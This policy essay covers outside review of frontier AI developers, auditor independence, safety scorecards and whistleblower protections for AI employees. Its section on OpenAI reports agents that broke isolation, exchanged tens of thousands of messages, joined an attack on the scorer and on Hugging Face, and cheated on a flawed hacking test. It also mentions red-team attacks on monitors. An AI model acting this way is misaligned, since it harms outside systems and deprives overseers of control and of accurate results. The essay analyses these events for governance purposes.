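METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report. The reviews came out on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report. Reviews that late can correct the record and improve the next report, but they can't influence the decisions Anthropic defended in the August report.

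In each of these cases Anthropic made the argument and METR checked it. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument may miss a danger that the company never considered. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead made its own assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. The four companies let METR test internal models and read their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work, far more than the 16 people in Anthropic's survey. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

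METR has also tested safeguards by attacking them. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and in October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. These findings are stronger evidence than a review of a company's reasoning, because an attack that gets past a monitor proves that the monitor has a gap.

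### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate its agents' behaviour, eight days after admitting that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood, who was working under contract to METR, went to OpenAI's offices, planning to spend two days there. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

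The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because some targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, and this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets had this problem. The question was reasonable, though the answer also suited OpenAI.

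OpenAI set the period covered by the investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators also had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They therefore could not explain why OpenAI had been slow to recognise the incident.

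Within those limits, they learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, at stealing answers. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that no outsider could have tested.

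The days OpenAI added to the original two made the public report much fuller and more accurate. On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that used the main message board. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent. To check the new set, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

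The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they had to take the company's word that it hadn't. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. OpenAI had built that model, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

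OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had over 100. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the cuts noted in the text. METR stood by those conclusions, but admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. The admission is to METR's credit, but it is also direct evidence that dependence on invitations can influence a reviewer who takes no fee.

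*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced criticism for giving METR, an outside evaluator, too little time and access. Anthropic said in September that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. Both arrangements are voluntary, so either company could end its own after a damaging report.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies made outside checking a formal promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which builds AI under the xAI name. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

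1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
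4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
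| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) | End of January 2027 |

Oddly, each company must hire an auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply, and it will write those standards itself. As Stan notes, the commitments set no deadline for the auditor to finish. They also don't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what records the auditor may see, or whether the public will ever read the findings. The reports go to the company's own board. The accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no new legal requirement, so a company that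 misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment.

The accord could still do some good, because a board committee that receives an auditor's written warning can't later claim it didn't know about the problem, and the warning may become evidence in a lawsuit or official investigation. Members of the public will benefit much less unless they can at least learn who the auditor is, what it examined and whether it found the controls adequate.

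Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028. Developers still choose their own auditors, but the published summaries give outsiders something to compare from year to year.

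### Licensed verification organisations

Several American bills would have the government approve the reviewers. In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this idea called regulatory markets. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete for companies' business.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft House bill, calls such a body an "independent verification organization" (IVO). A licensed IVO would audit whether a developer complied with the bill's rules on transparency and outside review, and assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the resulting reports, so an official outside the company would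 read them, which the accord does not guarantee.

It is harder to justify giving the second job to a private body. Under the draft, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by its likelihood and size. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, which is an expected loss of ten lives. If the IVO also expects the model to save 20 lives through better medicine, a simple count would find the safeguards adequate. But the people who die in the disaster may not be those whom the medicine would have saved, and many voters would reject the risk of such a large disaster even if the model were expected to save more lives than it took. An IVO that made this judgement would be deciding a question of values that belongs to a legislature. Legislators could avoid this by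 setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and asking IVOs only whether a developer had met it.

Licensing outside reviewers helps because the government can impose conditions before granting a licence. But if developers can choose among licensed bodies, those bodies still have an incentive to please their clients. An early version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have made this worse by giving certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. That would have attracted developers to whichever body granted certificates most easily.

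### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The best evidence on this incentive comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay private firms to audit their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

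Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence that auditors paid by their clients will tell them what they want to hear. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. The results are also harder to apply to AI, because a second engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but nobody can measure a "very low" risk of catastrophe. But auditors can check many narrower facts, such as whether filters were running on every platform, whether a test produced the published score, and when staff first learned of an incident. Those are the best subjects for a compulsory audit,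 and a second team could recheck a sample of them.

Financial auditing shows how reviewers' independence can be protected when the companies they review pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and it failed to stop the accounting fraud that led to Enron's collapse the next year. In 2002 Congress made a committee of independent directors at each listed company responsible for hiring its auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

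These inspections seem to help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign audit firms whose clients sold shares in the United States. Some worked in countries that barred the American inspectors. The firms that inspectors could reach were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. The study was not a randomized experiment, but it suggests that auditors do better work when someone can check it, even though the client still pays them. The accord gives a board committee a role like the one in the 2002 law, but it provides no inspector. There are so few developers and qualified reviewers that a shared fund and assigned auditors would also be practical, and they would address the problem more directly.

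### How a scorecard works

Civil society groups can review a company's safety claims without an invitation by using what it has published. In December 2025 the safety organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring method.

SaferAI based its 65 criteria on risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One is whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Each framework received a score between 0% (no mention of the subject) and 100% (the highest possible standard) on every criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published a reason for every score, so companies and readers can dispute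 each one.

Anthropic's result illustrates the arithmetic. Among the governance criteria, it scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, 75% for committing to outside compliance reviews and 25% for internal audit. If these were the only three and they counted equally, their average would be 58%. SaferAI gave the governance criteria different weights according to importance and arrived at 49% for all of them together. It calculated three other scores the same way and gave each of the four a quarter of the total:

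| Dimension | Anthropic's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 25% | 6.5 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 25% | 5.25 |
| Treating risks | 41% | 25% | 10.25 |
| Governance | 49% | 25% | 12.25 |
| Total | | 100% | 34.25, reported as 34% |

Anthropic came first and OpenAI second with 33%, but their order means little because it depends on the weighting. If identifying risks counted for 40% and each of the other three categories for 20%, OpenAI would lead by 33.0 to 32.6. The larger gaps are more reliable, with the median company scoring 18% and the lowest, Cohere, 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

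The scorecard also shows that xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards in its February 2025 framework. In the August version, xAI dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on wider evidence, including how the companies behave. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other companies received a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

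Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to measure how much companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, so it is weak evidence that any given company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Because the index measures only disclosure, IBM's high score is little evidence that its models are safer than other companies'.

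All three can embarrass a company into improving, but a company can raise some scores just by writing better documents. Stelling and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether companies keep their commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A company could also earn points for promising an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor.

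The choice of evidence can also change the rankings. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which considered more than frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this, but a group should probably not grade a document it helped write.

Scorecards are therefore better at exposing missing promises than at proving safety. This is useful under SB 53 because a developer can face a penalty for breaking a clear promise in its framework. A vague promise protects the developer from that penalty, and legislators can use low scores to find where a framework is vague.

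### Shared backgrounds and security risks

Reviewers and the people they review often come from the same small field. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, in January 2026. METR published a case for responsible scaling policies in September 2023, the month Anthropic adopted the first one. It now reviews reports that Anthropic writes under its policy, and has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

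METR relies on donations, but as a precaution it cannot accept any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It also received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to depend on any single company's credits. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows that friendly reviewers can still find serious faults, but people with similar training may agree too readily on which dangers deserve attention. A reviewer who mainly worries about AI escaping human control may never ask about discrimination or surveillance. The answer is to use reviewers from several backgrounds and have them disclose past jobs and funding. Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave very few people able to understand the evidence.

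The security objection to outside review is that every outsider with access gives attackers another way in. In March 2026 attackers stole a code that let METR use a company's public models, and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explains that a researcher had run AI agents on a personal server, where a flaw in an AI-written program silently switched off the login check. METR missed the theft partly because its own tests also use a lot of computing.

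In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally left unpublished data, some of it from private models, accessible to anyone who found a bug. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which believes the hackers never found it. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto separate systems.

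These lapses were serious for an organisation that companies trust with their secrets, but METR found no sign that attackers had obtained sensitive data. Developers take larger risks for their own convenience, as Anthropic did on its contractor platforms. They can also limit what reviewers take away, as OpenAI did by having METR work on its premises. METR (2026) reports that it restricts most of its services to approved devices and lets its researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to use.

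Secrecy can also protect the reviewer. In a pilot with AVERI, Google set up a test where the company cannot see the evaluator's questions, according to its own researchers. This stops a company from preparing its model for the test, and would be especially useful to a government body whose questions reveal what it knows about weapons or cyberattacks.

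## What the law protects when an employee discloses a danger

Employees see a developer's work all year, while outside reviewers see what the developer agrees to show them, often for only a few days. Employees know which tests the company dropped and which warnings a manager ignored, but the company pays their salaries and can damage their careers. Whistleblower laws limit how far an employer may use that power against someone who reports a danger, though these laws leave large gaps in protection for AI employees in the United States.

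### The 2024 exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Because OpenAI was privately held, its staff could sell their equity only in sales the company arranged, which gave it leverage over former employees. The law had offered Kokotajlo little help, but OpenAI backed down after the press reported the agreements.

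In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sweeping secrecy agreements, they wrote, kept them from speaking up about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked AI companies for four promises:

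- The company would not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned equity as punishment for it.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- Staff could also criticise openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- The company would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

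The last request was the boldest, though the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that year about OpenAI's allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements, according to his office. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate with five co-sponsors from both parties.

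### Why older laws fit AI badly

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Congress has passed protections for employees of private companies one industry at a time, usually after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis.

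Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer broke a rule. This works fairly well in aviation or nuclear power, where regulators have written so many safety rules that a serious danger nearly always involves a violation. But very few rules limit what an AI model may be able to do. In a letter that Capitol Releases reproduces, groups supporting Grassley's bill wrote that AI employees' disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

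Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned a government body that the agents might escape their test. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person, because the warning would have described a danger, and the employee might not have been able to name a statute that the test violated.

SB 53 narrows the gap indirectly by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency, so it can protect an engineer who reports that the company skipped a promised test. But this protection depends on what the company chose to promise, so employees have less to report if the framework contains few commitments.

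### The parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law defines who can use it, what they may report, how sure they must be and whom they may tell. It also defines what the employer may not do, how a court decides whether the employer did it, and what the employee receives if so. An employee who fails to meet any of the first four conditions usually loses all protection, however serious the danger.

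SB 53's new protections apply to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The definition covers a risk evaluator but may not cover an engineer who trains the model or a finance manager who notices that the company has stopped paying for safety tests. It also leaves out contractors, although Anthropic's filters were off for nearly a year on platforms that contractors used.

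Grassley's original bill already covers employees and independent contractors, past and present, though Sayidali and colleagues credit the later defence-bill version with adding contractors. Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays for the person's work. METR takes no payment from the developers it examines, which makes it more independent but would leave its researchers outside the bill's protection. If they told Congress what they had seen, a developer could probably end their access without breaking the proposed law.

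The report must also concern the right subject. SB 53 accepts two: a breach of the act itself, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The second requires the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Grassley's bill accepts three:

- any breach of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
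- a security lapse that could let somebody steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, and courts have not required a catastrophe to satisfy it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was making parks and a commuter road less safe, and the government later dismissed her. In her case, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Ten probable deaths next month could meet that test, but a general fear that AI will one day escape human control probably would not, although it was among the main worries in the Right to Warn letter. The standard is therefore easier to meet for an evaluator with a test result than for a researcher who distrusts the company's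 whole direction.

Sayidali and colleagues describe Grassley's bill as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger. The U.S. Senate text is narrower, because its list of protected disclosures includes the *failure to respond* to a danger but not the danger itself. If an evaluator told her manager about a problem the day she found it and the company fired her that afternoon, it could argue that the law did not apply because there was no failure to report yet. A court might reject such a perverse reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

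Under SB 53, Grassley's bill and New York law, employees do not have to be right about a danger, but they must reasonably believe what they report. This normally means that the employee believes it and that someone with the same training and information could believe it too. An evaluator with a test log easily meets this standard, while someone repeating a rumour may not. The rule is sensible because an employee who had to prove the danger first would need documents that the company controls.

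Whether an employee is protected can depend solely on whom they told. Paul Somers, a manager at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to his superiors and lost his job. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not use Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, because he had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most employees tell a manager first, so a law that does not cover reports to managers leaves them unprotected when they first speak up. SB 53 and Grassley's bill both cover such reports.

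Grassley's bill would forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower, even after the job ends. A company therefore could not punish a former employee by withholding equity. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. SB 53 goes further on contracts by forbidding developers to make agreements that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. This matters because most people will obey a gag clause that a court would never enforce, either because they do not know it is void or because they cannot afford to challenge it in court.

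The burden of proof often decides these cases, because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator three weeks after she complains and says that she missed deadlines. Under Grassley's bill, whose rule comes from aviation law, she has to show that her complaint was a *contributing factor* in the decision, and the timing helps her do so. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not". SB 53 divides the burden in the same way. The EU's Whistleblower Directive favors employees more. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its action. A company with another plausible reason for a dismissal can still make a case slow and uncertain, as in the dispute over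 a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026.

An employee who wins under Grassley's bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. Reinstatement is less valuable when colleagues know why she left. Somebody who earned $300,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work would receive $900,000 for lost pay. Kokotajlo had more than twice that sum at stake in equity, which he would have to claim under other losses. The bill offers no reward for information, unlike the Dodd-Frank programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties in large securities cases.

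Under the bill, an employee must first complain to the Labor Department and can go to court if it has not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for the lawsuit, but the aviation procedure it borrows for the first complaint allows only 90 days, and nothing in the bill clearly extends that deadline. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss the deadline for the complaint and lose her right to sue.

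### The laws and proposals in December 2026

SB 53's employee protections took effect with the rest of the act in January 2026. New York protects AI employees through section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers every industry. The state broadened that section in 2022. The EU's 2019 directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of that act. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe.

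None of the three federal proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. Grassley's bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions on the day he introduced it. A bill-tracking page, wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no further action as of June 2026. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for the bill in October. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

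The defence bill offered a better chance, because Congress passes one nearly every year. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to it. Filing an amendment does not add it to the bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the bill that the Senate ordered "to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call them up later but had not adopted them. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill that the full House had passed with one that only a committee had passed in the Senate. The Senate therefore seems not to have voted for the amendment, and negotiators from both chambers would have had to add it.

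The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Whether the negotiators kept the AI provision is unconfirmed. Even if they did, the provision protected nobody on that date, because both chambers still had to pass the text and the president had to sign it.

The third proposal is part of Obernolte and Trahan's House draft, which the Office of Rep. Obernolte released as *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It defines artificial intelligence in almost the same words as Grassley's bill. Sayidali and colleagues say all three federal proposals include a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration, though the House draft does so only "to an extent". They call Grassley's bill the strongest and say its defining feature is that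 it covers dangers that break no law, which suggests that the House draft offers less. If the draft's three-year override of state AI laws applied to SB 53's employee section, Californians could lose a protection already in force.

| Law or proposal | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of the act | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | In force |
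| Grassley's bill | Employees and contractors, past and present | Breach of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly the same as Grassley's bill | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Not law; place in the compromise text unconfirmed |
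| Great American AI Act | People who build frontier AI | Probably less than Grassley's bill | Internal and external recipients | Discussion draft |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, including legislators | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others with information from work | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | The employer and authorities; the public under certain conditions | In force for the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

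### One warning and five recipients

An evaluator at a large developer tests a model that the company plans to release in two weeks. She finds that it can guide an unskilled person in breaking into the control system of a small-town water plant. She thinks a successful attack could make about 20 people seriously ill and cost $40 million. The company's framework covers only catastrophes, so the release would break no promise and, as far as she knows, no American law. She tells her manager, who decides to go ahead with the release. She then tells, in turn, a state attorney general, a member of Congress, an outside safety group and a journalist. The company might fire her for any of these disclosures.

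In San Francisco, SB 53 would not protect her even when she speaks to her manager. The act covers employees like her, but 20 victims and $40 million in damage are far below its threshold. It would protect her only if she could reasonably believe that one attack might seriously injure more than 50 people. This gives an honest evaluator a reason to exaggerate the danger or wait until it grows. If the danger were catastrophic, the act would protect her conversations with her manager and the attorney general. It does not list state legislators as recipients, and it is uncertain whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

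Grassley's bill would help her much more. A known weakness with twenty likely victims should count as a substantial and specific danger. Her first talk with the manager is only probably protected, because the company has not yet failed to respond. Once he refuses, it has, and the bill would protect her if she went to any regulator, law enforcement agency or member of Congress, but not if she went to the safety group or the journalist. The defence-bill amendment would presumably have the same effect.

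If she worked in the company's New York office, she would already have most of this protection. Section 740 covers dangers even when no law has been broken, and its list of public bodies includes Congress, state legislatures and their individual members. It requires a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger, and she has made that effort. The same warning could therefore be protected in New York but be grounds for dismissal in San Francisco, where many more frontier AI employees work.

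In Dublin, she would have to connect the danger with a breach of the AI Act. She could, because the act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU Code of Practice names cyberattack among them. The company could reply that an attack on one small town is not systemic, but she would need only reasonable grounds for her belief. She could go to the authorities without telling her manager first. The directive's preamble treats telling elected officials, civil society groups or the media as public disclosure, so she would have to meet stricter conditions before going to any of them.

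| Law or proposal | Manager | Regulator | Legislator | Outside safety group | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Grassley's bill, if passed | Probably | Yes | Yes, in Congress | No | No |
| Defence-bill amendment, if passed | Probably | Yes | Yes, in Congress | No | No |
| Great American AI Act, if passed | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
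| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach | Yes, on the same basis | Under conditions | Under conditions | Under conditions |

### Whether to protect disclosure to outsiders

The Right to Warn signatories wanted protection for going public as a last resort. Current American law does not give private AI employees that protection, and Grassley's bill would not either. Federal employees already have it. In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled their overnight missions to save money on hotels. One marshal, Robert MacLean, complained to a supervisor and to an inspector general's office, but neither stopped the plan. He then told a television reporter, members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed its decision within a day. It fired him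 in 2006 after learning he was the source. The Supreme Court sided with him in 2015, holding by seven votes to two that no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure.

MacLean, an air marshal, had tried two official channels before he called a reporter, and the publicity worked almost at once. It is hard to explain why an air marshal should be freer to warn the press than someone who evaluates frontier AI.

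Officials responsible for AI have their own reasons to stay quiet. The Australian government knew about the Medicare portal for two weeks before it told the public, and the American administration has refused to release information about its testing framework. An attorney general who receives a warning under SB 53 does not have to act on it, and the public will see only anonymous yearly totals. The public learned of the alleged resistance to a wider investigation inside OpenAI because people familiar with the matter talked to Reuters. Any employees among them probably had no legal protection for doing so.

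Journalists and most members of Congress cannot easily tell whether the evaluator's result is alarming or routine. An outside safety group with technical staff could repeat the test on the released model, or tell the evaluator that she has misread the result. This would spare the company some false alarms, which may be why the Right to Warn signatories wanted an independent expert organisation among the official recipients of such disclosures.

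The strongest reason to refuse such protection is that the evidence of a danger may itself be dangerous. The evaluator's test transcript amounts to instructions for attacking a water plant. A regulator can store it securely and punish an official who leaks it, but nobody can recall it once a journalist's laptop has been hacked. Safety groups are not necessarily more secure than journalists. METR, one of the most experienced groups in the field, had credits stolen and left unpublished data exposed within a few months.

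Companies also have secrets worth stealing. If any employee could lawfully hand documents to any outsider, developers would probably show sensitive results to fewer people. Fewer employees could then notice a danger, which would defeat the purpose of the law. Some disclosures will also be mistaken or come from people with a grudge. A company cannot fully answer a false story without publishing the confidential material that disproves it.

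Opponents can also argue that access to Congress makes access to the press less necessary. The evaluator could approach any of 535 members, and the Constitution protects what members say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. This argument is good when a regulator has failed but at least one politician is interested, but weaker when no member's staff understands the technical danger or when both parties want the company to succeed.

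Even reporting a danger to officials carries a legal risk, which is often missing from the debate. A 2016 federal law protects people who give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not cover the evaluator, who suspects a danger but no violation. Grassley's bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information, so a company might argue that passing on its trade secrets was unlawful and therefore not protected. Congress should close this gap whatever it decides about disclosures to journalists, since a regulator can do little with a warning that leaves out the evidence.

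The EU directive takes a middle position. It protects a person who goes public after reporting to the authorities, with or without telling the employer first, if nobody has taken appropriate action within the deadline. This is generally three months, or six for authorities in justified cases. The person may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities will retaliate or do little. The directive is right to put reporting to the authorities before going public, but its deadlines suit slower industries. The evaluator's model will be on sale in two weeks, so she would have to rely on the exception for urgent danger, and she might lose her job before finding out whether a court agreed with her.

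American legislators could adopt the same order with shorter deadlines, and could protect a warning without protecting the disclosure of all the evidence behind it. The evaluator can tell a journalist, without handing over her transcript, that the company's own test found the model could help someone attack a water plant and that managers chose to release it anyway. A law could protect that statement once an authority had failed to act within, say, two weeks, or sooner in an emergency, and still let the company punish her for disclosing the attack instructions, the model's weights or details of an unrepaired security flaw.

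That line will not settle every case. The government argued that MacLean's disclosure was dangerous because it revealed to hijackers which flights would have no marshals, and he could not have given the warning without revealing that secret. When publicly revealing that a danger exists would itself help an attacker, the law should direct employees to officials, Congress or a body with secure premises and its own experts, and give that body the power to demand an answer from the company.

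## Setting up a disclosure channel and acting on what it receives

Even a well-drafted whistleblower law mostly governs what happens to an employee after a dispute. Whether anyone fixes the danger depends on who receives the report and what they do with it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal reporting channel but leaves most of the design to them.

### Taking in a report

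The act requires a "reasonable" channel that accepts anonymous reports. Under the text at FindLaw, a covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Protection against retaliation requires a reasonable belief, which is a stricter test than good faith, so the law would not protect some employees who may use the channel if the company identified them.

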